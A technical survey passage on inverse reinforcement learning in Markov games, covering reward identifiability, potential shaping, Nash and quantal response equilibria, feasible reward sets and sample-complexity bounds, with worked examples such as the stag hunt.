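# Inverse reinforcement learning in Markov games: recovering rewards in cooperative, zero-sum and general-sum play

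## What is being recovered, and from what?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's objective from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, and looks for the behaviour that collects the most reward. IRL starts with observed behaviour and looks for the rewards that would make it sensible. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, trace the problem to Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether optimal behaviour reveals the coefficients of a quadratic cost, and to economists who inferred utility functions from choices in the 1970s. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list more recent uses, including studying animal behaviour and training machines on tasks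 whose reward is hard to write down.

Recovering an agent's reward lets us compute what it would do after the environment changes. Copying its behaviour is simpler, but the copied policy fits only the environment it came from. When several agents share an environment, each has its own reward and its best action depends on what the others do, so the same play can fit many different sets of rewards.

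### Decision processes and Markov games

The single-agent setting is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the agent is in a state $s$, picks an action $a$, receives a reward $R(s,a)$, and moves to a next state $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. These transition probabilities are the dynamics. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. A discount factor $\gamma$, at least 0 and below 1, shrinks later rewards: at $\gamma=0.9$, a point that arrives ten steps from now counts for about 0.35 of a point today. The value function is the expected discounted total from a state onwards, and the Q-function is the same total when the first action is fixed:

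$$V^\pi(s)=\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t\ge 0}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)\,\Big|\,s_0=s\Big],\qquad Q^\pi(s,a)=R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V^\pi(s').$$

Rearranging the second formula gives the reward $R$ as Q minus the discounted expected value of the next state. Computing that expected value requires the transition probabilities $P$. *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (2026) notes that recovering rewards directly from play in games also requires these probabilities.

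A Markov game replaces the single action with a joint action $\mathbf a=(a_1,\dots,a_n)$, one entry per player. The joint action determines the next-state probabilities $P(s'\mid s,\mathbf a)$ and every player's reward $R_i(s,\mathbf a)$. Lloyd Shapley introduced the model in 1953 as the "stochastic game" and proved that it has a stationary equilibrium (Solan and Vieille, 2015, *Stochastic games*). Each player $i$ has its own $V_i$ and $Q_i(s,\mathbf a)$. If the other players' policies are fixed, player $i$ faces an ordinary MDP whose rewards and dynamics are averaged over the others' actions. Freihaut and Ramponi use this reduction to extend single-agent results to games in *On Feasible Rewards in Multi-agent Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

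The players' rewards in a Markov game can be related in three ways. In a fully cooperative game, all players have the same reward, $R_1=\dots=R_n$, as when two robots carry a table together. In a two-player zero-sum game, such as chess, $R_1=-R_2$. A general-sum game has no such restriction. For example, two drivers merging into one lane both want to avoid a crash, but each wants to go first. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore has to recover only one reward function in the first two cases, but one for each player in the general case.

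### What optimal behaviour leaves open

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell gave the first algorithms for the single-agent problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. They assumed that the observed policy is optimal and that the reward depends on the state alone. Write $P_{\pi}$ for the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed actions, and $P_a$ for the matrix when the agent takes action $a$ everywhere. The current reward $R(s)$ is the same whatever the agent does next, so it drops out of the comparison between actions, and the policy is optimal exactly when $P_\pi V^\pi \ge P_a V^\pi$ in every state and for every $a$. Since $V^\pi=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R$, this becomes a set of linear inequalities in the unknown reward:

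$$(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}R\;\ge\;0\quad\text{for every action }a.$$

Any constant reward passes. If $R=c$ everywhere, then every state is worth $c/(1-\gamma)$, no action leads to a better state than any other, and both sides of each comparison are equal, so a constant reward "explains" a policy and its exact opposite equally well. Ng and Russell used linear programming to choose, among the rewards that pass, one that separates the observed policy as widely as possible from its competitors. This is a sensible tie-break, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the analyst, not the data.

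Throwing out constants does not get rid of the problem, because rewards with plenty of structure can be equivalent too. Take any function $\Phi$ of the state, called a potential, and add to each step the term

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

Along a trajectory these terms cancel in pairs, because the $\gamma\Phi(s')$ added when the agent enters $s'$ offsets the $-\Phi(s')$ added one step later. Only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and the agent's actions cannot affect it. Suppose $\gamma=0.9$ and $\Phi$ is 10 in one state and 0 elsewhere. Entering that state adds 9 to the reward, and leaving on the next step subtracts 10, which discounts to 9 at the moment of entry. Staying there forever subtracts 1 per step, which also discounts to a total of 9. Every Q-value in a state $s$ shifts by the same $-\Phi(s)$, so the best action does not change.

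Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that this "potential-based shaping" preserves optimal policies in every MDP, and that no other additive bonus is guaranteed to do so without further knowledge of the MDP. They wanted to speed up learning with extra rewards, and traced several well-known bugs in that practice to bonuses of the wrong form. For IRL, the theorem means that no amount of optimal behaviour can distinguish $R$ from $R+F$.

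The ambiguity is even wider within one known environment. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) showed in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that an optimal policy, even one that uses every optimal action, determines the reward only up to changes that keep the same actions optimal. Any reward in the resulting set is enough to find an optimal policy for the same environment. The choice matters in a new environment because, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) stresses, rewards that agree on the observed behaviour can have different optimal policies there.

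This is consistent with the 1999 theorem that shaping is harmless in *every* MDP, because the theorem concerns a bonus that depends on the state the agent actually reaches. A reward of the form $R(s,a)$ has to contain the average of that bonus over next states, calculated with the old transition probabilities. In an environment with different transition probabilities, the averaged bonus no longer cancels.

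### What noisy behaviour adds

An optimal agent picks the better of two actions whether the margin is a hundredth of a point or a hundred points. Its behaviour reveals the top choice and nothing about relative differences, which is the contrast that *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) draws with noisier policies. The usual remedy is to assume a particular kind of noise. In the maximum-entropy model the agent maximises its reward plus a bonus for randomness: $\lambda$ times the entropy of its action probabilities, where $\lambda>0$ is the temperature. The best policy is then a softmax,

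$$\pi(a\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(Q(s,a')/\lambda\big)},\qquad V(s)=\lambda\log\sum_{a}\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\lambda\big),$$

with the future entropy bonuses included in $Q$. Every action has positive probability, and better ones have more. As $\lambda$ falls to zero the agent becomes an ordinary optimiser. Dividing the probabilities of two actions removes the denominator, and a logarithm does the rest:

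$$Q(s,a)-Q(s,b)=\lambda\,\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi(b\mid s)}.$$

If an agent in some state goes left 80% of the time and right 20%, and $\lambda=1$, then left is worth $\log(0.8/0.2)=\log 4\approx 1.39$ more than right. At $\lambda=2$ the same frequencies would imply a difference of 2.77, so when the temperature $\lambda$ is unknown, the scale of the difference is too. The estimate is also more sensitive to error when one action is rare. At $\lambda=1$, misjudging 80% as 79% changes it by 0.06, whereas misjudging 99% as 98% changes it by 0.70.

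The 1.39 is a difference in Q and not yet in reward. Let $\gamma=0.9$, and suppose left leads to a state worth 2 and right to a state worth 3. The future then favours right by 0.9, so the immediate reward for left must be higher by $1.39+0.9=2.29$. If the two future values are swapped, the gap in immediate reward is only 0.49. Cao and colleagues proved that nothing in the policy settles which it is. For *any* function $v$ of the state, the reward

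$$R(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')$$

yields exactly the observed policy, with $v$ as its value function, and no other rewards do. With $|\mathcal S|$ states the data leave $|\mathcal S|$ free numbers, one per state. This is potential shaping again, and Skalse and colleagues reached the same conclusion for rewards that may also depend on the next state, where a further freedom appears: one can move reward between possible next states so long as the average stays put.

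So softmax noise greatly reduces the ambiguity but does not remove it, and more data from the same environment will not resolve the rest. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) explain that the policy has zero sensitivity to the reward along the shaping directions, so no number of demonstrations can estimate those components. Cao and colleagues showed that observing behaviour for the same reward under two sufficiently different dynamics or discount factors determines that reward up to an added constant.

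In practice, researchers rarely know the exact action probabilities. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses the common method of maximum likelihood, searching for the reward whose softmax policy makes the recorded actions most probable, with a penalty term to choose among rewards that fit equally well. The gain over the optimal-policy case depends on the noise actually having the softmax form. Skalse and Abate doubt that the noise in human behavior does, citing observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard models.

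### Equilibria

With several players "optimal" has no meaning until one specifies what the others do, and an equilibrium concept supplies that. Write $\pi_{-i}$ for the policies of everyone except player $i$. In a Nash equilibrium no player gains by changing its own policy alone:

$$V_i^{(\pi_i,\pi_{-i})}(s)\ \ge\ V_i^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}(s)\quad\text{for every player } i,\text{ state } s\text{ and alternative }\pi_i'.$$

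If each of two suspects gains one point by betraying the other, whatever the other does, mutual betrayal is the only Nash equilibrium.

Nash players randomise independently. A correlated equilibrium drops that requirement, as Yu, Song and Ermon (2019), in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain. It is a distribution $\sigma(\mathbf a\mid s)$ over joint actions, from which a mediator draws and privately recommends to each player its part. No player gains by switching from a recommended $a_i$ to some other $a_i'$:

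$$\sum_{\mathbf a_{-i}}\sigma(a_i,\mathbf a_{-i}\mid s)\,\big[Q_i(s,a_i,\mathbf a_{-i})-Q_i(s,a_i',\mathbf a_{-i})\big]\ \ge\ 0.$$

A traffic light is the standard example: a driver who sees red knows that the cross traffic has green, and prefers to wait.

A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) applies the softmax rule to every player at once. Each responds noisily to the others' equally noisy play:

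$$\pi_i(a_i\mid s)=\frac{\exp\big(\tfrac1\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\mathbf a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}[Q_i(s,a_i,\mathbf a_{-i})]\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\big(\tfrac1\lambda\,\mathbb E_{\mathbf a_{-i}\sim\pi_{-i}}[Q_i(s,a_i',\mathbf a_{-i})]\big)}.$$

Each suspect betrays 73% of the time at $\lambda=1$ and about 98% of the time at $\lambda=0.25$. Here $\lambda$ is the temperature, but Yu and colleagues use it for the inverse temperature, which Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) call $\eta$ in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games*.

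To measure how far a set of policies is from equilibrium, Freihaut and Ramponi use the Nash gap, the most that any player could gain by deviating alone:

$$\mathcal E(\pi)=\max_i\ \max_{\pi_i'}\ \Big(V_i^{(\pi_i',\pi_{-i})}-V_i^{\pi}\Big).$$

The Nash gap is zero exactly at a Nash equilibrium, and Bergerault and colleagues call policies with a gap of at most $\epsilon$ an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium. For the suspects at $\lambda=1$, the gap is 0.27, because each loses one point whenever it does not betray, which happens 27% of the time. So a method that reproduces a QRE perfectly will usually have a positive Nash gap under the true rewards.

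### Access to the dynamics

Separating present from future reward requires some knowledge of $P$, and methods differ in how they get it. There are four levels of access to $P$, ordered from most to least.

1. $P$ known. The analyst has the full table of transition probabilities, as for a board game with written rules. Cao and colleagues' formula presupposes this, and so do the Markov-game results in *Blind Inverse Game Theory* (2025).
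2. A generative model. A simulator returns a sampled next state for any state and joint action the analyst cares to name. Freihaut and Ramponi spread their samples evenly over all such combinations, so that a situation the players never enter costs no more to explore than a common one.
3. Interaction with the environment. The learner can act, but it sees only the states that its own actions lead to. Yu and colleagues train policies this way under unknown dynamics, while the expert demonstrations stay fixed from the start.
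4. Recorded trajectories only. *MA-UITD* (2026), a method for inferring rewards from social behaviour, works under this restriction and allows no further contact with the environment.

At the last level one can still estimate $P$ by counting how often each next state followed each state and action. Cao and colleagues note that these estimates converge if every state-action pair keeps recurring, and that a softmax agent guarantees this as long as every state is reachable from every other. Nash play doesn't guarantee it, because the players may never choose some joint actions, and the data then don't show which states those actions lead to.

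### Three choices

A method for Markov games therefore requires three choices before any data is used. The first is a reward-structure prior, an assumption about the form of the rewards or how they relate. The rewards may be shared, opposed, separable into one part per player's action, or, as Bergerault and colleagues assume, linear in known features. The second is an equilibrium concept, which turns rewards into predicted play. The third is an access assumption about $P$. The earliest single-agent work already made a choice of each kind, assuming that the reward depended on the state alone, the demonstrator was exactly optimal, and the analyst knew the transition probabilities.

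## How much of a reward does equilibrium play reveal?

Suppose the players are at a Nash equilibrium of a general-sum game, and the analyst assumes nothing about how their rewards are related. Freihaut and Ramponi define the feasible reward set for this case as all the rewards under which the observed policies are a Nash equilibrium. This is the single-agent definition with "equilibrium" in place of "optimal", but it admits many more rewards in a game, because an equilibrium only requires that no player could do better by changing its own policy while the others keep theirs.

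### The stag hunt

Two hunters each choose Stag or Hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. With the payoffs in the second column below, (Stag, Stag) and (Hare, Hare) are both Nash equilibria because each hunter does best by matching the other's choice.

Now suppose the analyst sees (Stag, Stag). Feasibility requires only that

$$R_1(\text{Stag},\text{Stag})\ge R_1(\text{Hare},\text{Stag}),\qquad R_2(\text{Stag},\text{Stag})\ge R_2(\text{Stag},\text{Hare}).$$

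These inequalities involve four of the game's eight payoffs. They don't constrain what player 1 earns when player 2 hunts hare, because player 1 never faced that situation. The last two columns show two games from Freihaut and Ramponi that fit the observation.

| Outcome (player 1, player 2) | Stag hunt | "Stag is always best" | "Avoid double Hare" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stag, Stag | 4, 4 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
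| Stag, Hare | 0, 3 | 0, 0 | −1, 2 |
| Hare, Stag | 3, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, −1 |
| Hare, Hare | 2, 2 | −1, −1 | −10, −10 |
| Pure Nash equilibria | both Stag; both Hare | both Stag | both Stag; either mismatch |

"Stag is always best" removes the coordination problem, because Stag gives each hunter a higher reward whatever the other does. "Avoid double Hare" is close to the opposite of a stag hunt, because if one hunter chooses Hare, the other does better choosing Stag.

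The same thing happens in every state of a Markov game. Take two players with actions $a$ and $b$, and suppose that in state $s$ they always play $a^*(s)$ and $b^*(s)$. Player 1's reward is feasible exactly when some value function $V$ and some penalty $G\ge 0$, with $G(s,a^*(s))=0$, satisfy

$$R_1(s,a,b^*(s))=V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a,b^*(s))\,V(s')-G(s,a).$$

This is the single-agent answer for an opponent who never changes, and it requires the transition probabilities. It covers $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|$ entries of a reward table that has $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A||\mathcal B|$. With five actions each, four fifths of player 1's rewards are completely free. (Freihaut and Ramponi's appendix prints the formula for all joint actions, which would tie down the remaining rewards as well. Both of their own alternative games violate that version, so the restriction to $b^*(s)$ has to be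 there.)

They also consider a stricter definition, under which a feasible reward must explain every equilibrium of the true game. In the stag hunt, adding (Hare, Hare) to the observations requires $R_1(\text{Hare},\text{Hare})\ge R_1(\text{Stag},\text{Hare})$, which both alternative games violate. But a group of players usually settles on one equilibrium, and computing even one is intractable in general-sum games, as Freihaut and Ramponi acknowledge. The stricter set is what an analyst would like to have, but it is of little practical use as a method.

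### Solving the recovered game

The extra rewards cause harm when someone solves the recovered game and uses the solution. Freihaut and Ramponi construct an example in which the harm grows with the horizon. Two players start in a state where each chooses $a_1$ or $a_2$. If both choose $a_1$, they receive rewards of 3 and 2 in the first step and move to a state that gives each of them 1 per step forever. If both choose $a_2$, they receive 2 and 3 and move to a different state that also gives each of them 1 per step forever. If their choices differ, they receive nothing in the first step or any later one. Both players therefore want to match, but the first slightly prefers matching on $a_1$ and the second on $a_2$.

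The analyst sees both players choose $a_1$. Here is one feasible reward. The state after a mismatch now pays 1 per step, the same as the state the players actually reached, and the state after a joint $a_2$ pays −1. On the first step each player gets 2 if the other plays $a_1$, whatever it plays itself. If the other plays $a_2$, it gets −1 for $a_1$ and −2 for $a_2$. Neither player can gain by leaving $(a_1,a_1)$, so the observed play is still an equilibrium. Unfortunately both mismatches are now equilibria too. If the players follow one of them in the true game, they earn nothing, when by switching alone player 1 or player 2 could have collected up to

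$$3+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma},$$

which is 12 at $\gamma=0.9$ and 102 at $\gamma=0.99$. This is the Nash gap of order $1/(1-\gamma)$ in Freihaut and Ramponi's result. If a solver returns the three pure equilibria of the recovered game equally often, the expected gap is at least $2/(3(1-\gamma))$.

Freihaut and Ramponi's result is too strong as stated, because it covers any algorithm that returns a feasible, non-constant reward. An algorithm could give each player a reward of 1 for repeating its observed action and 0 for anything else. The observed play would then be the only equilibrium under the returned reward, and its gap in the true game is zero. The proof does show that feasibility alone gives no guarantee about the gap. The reward in this example is also not very useful, because rewarding players for repeating observed actions is just imitation. They suggest, as future work, an algorithm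 that looks for rewards under which the observed equilibrium is the only one. The example suggests that such an algorithm would need a further criterion for choosing among those rewards.

They simulated this game 10,000 times. In each run, they picked a reward that fitted the observed equilibrium, solved the recovered game, chose one of its equilibria at random and measured how much a player could gain against it in the true game. New equilibria appeared, and they were exploitable.

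IRL did better in Freihaut and Ramponi's second experiment, in which two agents cross a 3×3 grid to their own goals. The demonstrations came from a Nash equilibrium in which every move succeeds. Freihaut and Ramponi estimated the feasible set, picked the reward that separated observed actions most widely from the alternatives, and compared the result with behaviour cloning, which copies the observed actions. In the original grid, cloning could do better when there were few samples. It still did reasonably well when the "up" move in some cells worked only half the time. But when an obstacle was added in the middle of the grid, the cloned agent 1 never reached its goal, which gave the largest possible Nash gap, and the recovered reward transferred better. One observed equilibrium can therefore be enough in an easy game, but the theory gives the analyst no way to tell in advance that a game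 is easy.

### What noisy play determines

In a quantal response equilibrium every action has positive probability, so each player faces every action the other might take. This reveals the missing part of the stag hunt's rewards only on average.

Player 1's policy is $\mu(a\mid s)$ and player 2's is $\nu(b\mid s)$. Player 1's reward has $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A||\mathcal B|$ unknown entries, but its policy gives at most $|\mathcal A|-1$ independent ratios in each state, or $|\mathcal S|(|\mathcal A|-1)$ in all. With 10 states and five actions for each player, that makes 40 equations for 250 unknowns. More data makes these equations more accurate but doesn't add new ones.

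The equations themselves show what is missing. Taking the logarithm of the QRE formula gives

$$\lambda\log\mu(a\mid s)=\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)\,Q(s,a,b)-V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is $\lambda$ times the log of the softmax denominator. Substituting $Q=R+\gamma\sum_{s'}PV$ and rearranging,

$$\underbrace{\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)\,R(s,a,b)}_{R^\nu(s,a)}=\lambda\log\mu(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P^\nu(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

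Here $P^\nu$ averages the transition probabilities over the opponent's actions in the same way. The individual rewards $R(s,a,b)$ appear only inside the sum on the left, so the most an analyst can learn from player 1's behaviour is $R^\nu$, the reward averaged over the opponent's policy. The right-hand side is Cao and colleagues' single-agent formula with the opponent treated as part of the environment, and $V$ is again free. Bergerault and colleagues state the result for one-shot games, where the analyst can learn the averaged reward up to a constant.

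If a reward fits, so does that reward plus any function $D(s,a,b)$ that averages to zero over the opponent's actions, $\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)D(s,a,b)=0$. With these functions and the free values $V$, the feasible rewards for one player form a set of dimension $|\mathcal S||\mathcal A|(|\mathcal B|-1)+|\mathcal S|$, which is 210 out of 250 in the example. The reward is easier to identify in a zero-sum game because both players' policies give equations about the same reward, and *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* gives rank conditions under which these equations determine the reward.

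A small coordination game shows how much information about the reward can be lost in the average. Each player gets 1 if their actions match and 0 otherwise, and $\lambda=0.6/\log 4\approx 0.43$. In one QRE, each player chooses action 1 with probability 0.8. The analyst then computes $\lambda\log(0.8/0.2)=0.6$. This is the correct average advantage of action 1, because action 1 matches the other player's action 80% of the time and action 2 matches it 20% of the time.

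Suppose player 1's reward for action 1 changes by −2 when player 2 also plays action 1 and by +8 when player 2 plays action 2. The average change is $0.8\times(-2)+0.2\times 8=0$. If player 2's reward changes in the same way, the 80% play is still a QRE at the same temperature. But the players now want to mismatch, and the pure Nash equilibria of the altered game are the two outcomes that give zero reward in the true one. If player 2 started choosing at random, player 1 would do the same under the true reward, but would choose action 1 99.9% of the time under the altered reward. Bergerault and colleagues prove that watching one fixed pair of policies can leave this kind of ambiguity even with unlimited data, so they argue for choosing the opponent's policy actively.

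Freihaut and Ramponi also repeated their simulation with a QRE as the observed play. They found no new pure equilibria in the recovered games and a much higher correlation between the recovered rewards and the true ones. They attribute this to QRE play exploring the game better. Better exploration may explain the correlation, but it can't rule out new equilibria, because the feasible set of any two-player, two-action game with full-support play contains rewards like the altered one above. Their simulation didn't pick such a reward, so whether new equilibria appear depends on the rule for choosing among feasible rewards.

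### A second environment, and separable rewards

In the single-agent problem, a second environment can remove the freedom in $V$. Freihaut and Ramponi carry this over to the averaged reward. Suppose player 1 faces opponent policies $\nu_1$ and $\nu_2$, with discount factors $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$, and its averaged reward is the same in both cases. The formula for $R^\nu$ then has two right-hand sides that must be equal, and the unknowns are the two value functions, $2|\mathcal S|$ numbers. Let $P^{\nu}_{a}$ be the matrix of averaged transition probabilities when player 1 takes action $a$. The averaged reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if

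$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1P^{\nu_1}_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2P^{\nu_2}_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1P^{\nu_1}_{a_{|\mathcal A|}} & I-\gamma_2P^{\nu_2}_{a_{|\mathcal A|}}\end{pmatrix}=2|\mathcal S|-1.$$

The rank is one short of the number of columns because a constant added to the reward never shows in behaviour. When the analyst has to estimate the transitions, the condition is still checkable: if the estimated matrix passes with enough room to spare, so does the true one. Estimating the averaged transitions to within $\varepsilon$ takes on the order of $|\mathcal S|^2|\mathcal A||\mathcal B|/\varepsilon^2$ samples, up to logarithms. (The paper's main text drops one factor of $|\mathcal S|$ that its appendix includes.)

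Freihaut and Ramponi suggest that this is easier to satisfy in a game than in a single-agent problem, since a new opponent already changes the dynamics that player 1 faces. But the theorem requires $R^{\nu_1}=R^{\nu_2}$, which removes most of that advantage. In the matching game, action 1 earns 0.8 on average against an opponent who plays it 80% of the time and 0.5 against one who chooses at random, so the theorem doesn't apply. It would apply if the opponent could affect where player 1 goes without affecting what player 1 earns on the way, as when one robot blocks another's path. Exclusion restrictions in economics are a related assumption.

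To recover more than an average, Freihaut and Ramponi assume that the reward is separable:

$$R(s,a,b)=R_A(s,a)+R_B(s,b).$$

Player 1's reward then depends on its own action and on the opponent's, but not on how the two combine. In the example with 10 states and five actions per player, this reduces the number of unknowns from 250 to 100. The assumption excludes the stag hunt and every other game that rewards players for matching or mismatching actions.

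If the opponent plays the same policy $\nu$ in two environments with different dynamics, the averaged reward is $R_A(s,a)$ plus $\sum_b\nu(b\mid s)R_B(s,b)$. The second term depends only on the state and is the same in both environments, so it cancels when the analyst equates the averaged rewards from the two environments, and the rank condition above applies again. Freihaut and Ramponi conclude that $R_A$ is identifiable, though strictly the analyst recovers it only up to an unknown function of the state. That is enough to compare player 1's own actions within a state, but not to determine which opponent actions player 1 prefers.

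To learn $R_B$ as well, the opponent's policy has to change between environments. Freihaut and Ramponi fix $R_B(s,b_0)=0$ for a reference action $b_0$, which leaves $|\mathcal S|(|\mathcal B|+1)$ unknowns, counting both value functions. They then require a rank of $|\mathcal S|(|\mathcal B|+1)-1$ for identification up to a constant. (Their main text doubles the first term by mistake, which would exceed the number of columns.)

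No game can meet this condition. Suppose the opponent plays $b_1$ 80% of the time in one environment and 50% in the other, regardless of the state, and player 1 receives an extra 10 points whenever the opponent plays $b_1$. Player 1 now expects 8 extra points per step in the first environment and 5 in the second, and it can't change either number. Its behaviour therefore stays the same in both, although the bonus is not a constant and the reference action doesn't remove it. If the opponent's policy varies with the state, a bonus that varies with the state has the same effect. Algebraically, each value function can shift by its own constant while $R_B$ absorbs the difference, so at least two directions remain free where the condition allows one. The separable case therefore gives a positive result about a player's own actions, but the claim about the full reward needs a further assumption.

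### How many samples it takes

So far the policies and the dynamics have been exact. In practice the analyst has estimates $\hat\mu$, $\hat\nu$ and $\hat P$. Freihaut and Ramponi show that for every feasible reward $R$ of the true problem, the estimated problem has a feasible reward $\hat R$ with

$$|R-\hat R|\le\frac{2}{\nu(b\mid s)\,\hat\nu(b\mid s)}\Big(\lambda\big|\log\tfrac{\mu(a\mid s)}{\hat\mu(a\mid s)}\big|+\gamma\max_{b'}\Big|\sum_{s'}V(s')\big(P-\hat P\big)(s'\mid s,a,b')\Big|+R_{\max}\|\nu-\hat\nu\|_1\Big).$$

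Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward in absolute value. The first two terms, familiar from the single-agent problem, come from errors in the player's own policy and in the dynamics. The third is specific to games, since misjudging player 2 distorts the estimate of player 1's reward. The printed bound understates this distortion, because an error in $\nu$ also averages the transitions wrongly, which adds a term of order $\gamma R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$ times the same distance. The fraction in front comes from solving for one entry of an average. If player 2 plays $b$ 2% of the time, the analyst has to divide by 0.02 to recover the reward against $b$.

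With a generative model that the analyst samples evenly over all states and joint actions, and with every action probability at least $\Delta$, the number of samples needed for accuracy $\varepsilon$ is

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{\gamma^2R_{\max}^2\,|\mathcal S||\mathcal A||\mathcal B|}{(1-\gamma)^4\,\varepsilon^2\,\Delta^4}\right),$$

where the tilde hides logarithms. With more players, $|\mathcal A||\mathcal B|$ becomes the product of everyone's action counts, which grows exponentially. For a pure Nash equilibrium the same expression holds without $\Delta^4$, since one look at each state reveals a deterministic policy. The $\Delta^4$ makes low temperatures expensive. For the two suspects, lowering $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.25 cuts the probability of the rarer action from 0.27 to 0.018, which raises the bound by a factor of about 50,000.

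Accuracy here means that every reward in the true feasible set has a close counterpart in the estimated set, and vice versa. It doesn't mean that the analyst can identify the true reward. For noisy play, closeness also refers to what a player could gain in the game with entropy bonuses, which differs from the ordinary Nash gap.

The $\gamma^2$ in the formula belongs only to the part of the bound that concerns transitions. At $\gamma=0$, a one-shot game, the formula gives a sample count of zero, but the analyst still has to estimate how often the players choose each action. *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games* (Barbara, Poiani and colleagues, 2026) studies this estimation for Nash play in one-shot games. For two players with $n$ actions each, it derives how many observed rounds it takes to learn the whole feasible set to within $\epsilon$, with probability at least $1-\delta$.

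If the play is an exact equilibrium, no finite number is enough in general. Say the column player always plays column 1 and the row player always plays row 2. Barbara and colleagues write payoffs as losses, so the row player's loss in row 2 must be no larger than its loss in row 1. But if the row player chooses row 1 even once in a million rounds, equilibrium requires the two losses to be *equal*. The feasible sets are far apart, and the data look identical until the rare action turns up. Assuming that every action in use has probability at least $\pi_{\min}$ solves the problem, and the number of rounds is then of order

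$$\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{\log\big(1/(1-\pi_{\min})\big)}+\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

The first term is the number of rounds needed to see every action that the players use, about 300 for $\pi_{\min}=0.01$ and $\delta=0.05$. The second is the number needed to measure the frequencies. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can do better, up to constants and logarithms, and that a simple method does this well. It counts the actions, then returns every pair of payoff matrices for which the observed frequencies are an equilibrium.

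Approximate play is easier in one way and harder in another. Suppose each player is only within $\alpha$ of its best response. In the example, if the row player chooses row 1 with probability $\pi$, its loss in row 2 minus its loss in row 1 can be anywhere from $-\alpha/\pi$ to $\alpha/(1-\pi)$, within the limits on payoffs. As $\pi$ shrinks, this range approaches the one for $\pi=0$, so very rare actions stop mattering and the analyst needs no $\pi_{\min}$. The price is a factor of $1/\alpha$ on everything:

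$$\frac{n+\log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon^2\,\alpha}.$$

This rate is also the best possible when $\epsilon$ is small, roughly below $1/\sqrt n$. A cruder analysis would give $1/\alpha^2$. Barbara and colleagues get a better dependence on $\alpha$ because the problematic actions have a combined probability of at most $\alpha/2$, and the observed frequency of such rare events varies little.

These rates hold for both zero-sum and general-sum games. They grow with $n$ rather than with $n^2$, the number of entries in a payoff matrix, because the analyst only has to learn the two strategies, which determine the set. The rates don't depend on the size of that set, which contains the zero matrix after any number of rounds.

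### Is the noisy equilibrium unique?

Freihaut and Ramponi turned to noisy play because, they argue, entropy regularisation leaves a game with only one equilibrium. Solving the recovered game would then no longer risk producing a new equilibrium. They cite a paper by Leonardos, Piliouras and Spendlove on multi-agent competition, and Barbara and colleagues mention the same idea in passing. The claim is correct for zero-sum games. In a one-shot zero-sum game, player 1 maximises and player 2 minimises the same function, $\mu^\top R\nu+\lambda H(\mu)-\lambda H(\nu)$, where $H$ is entropy. This function is strictly concave in $\mu$ and strictly convex in $\nu$, so it has a single saddle point. Discounting extends the argument to Markov games by making the value of each state unique.

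For general-sum games the claim is false, and the matching game is a counterexample. If the other player chooses action 1 with probability $p$, then action 1 is worth $p-(1-p)=2p-1$ more than action 2. A symmetric QRE therefore has to satisfy

$$p=\frac{1}{1+\exp\!\big(-(2p-1)/\lambda\big)}.$$

One solution is always $p=1/2$. Setting $m=2p-1$ turns the equation into $m=\tanh(m/(2\lambda))$. The right-hand side has slope $1/(2\lambda)$ at zero, which exceeds 1 when $\lambda<1/2$, so the equation then has two more solutions. At $\lambda\approx0.43$ the solutions are $p=0.2$, 0.5 and 0.8, and at $\lambda=0.25$ they are about 0.02, 0.5 and 0.98. Each player has only one softmax response to a *fixed* opponent, but more than one pair of strategies can be softmax responses to each other.

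Economists already know this. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (2010) states that equilibria of this kind always exist but need not be unique. *Bifurcation Mechanism Design* (2017) finds the same pattern in two-action coordination games generally, where two extra equilibria appear once a player's temperature falls below a threshold. *Dynamics of Boltzmann Q-Learning in Two-Player Two-Action Games* (2011) describes games in which softmax learners can settle at any of several points even when there is only one Nash equilibrium.

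Enough noise does restore uniqueness. Wang (2026), in *Sharp Spectral Thresholds for Logit Fixed Points*, proves a condition that, for a one-shot game with two players, comes to

$$\max_i\ \|\Pi R_i\Pi\|_2<2\lambda,$$

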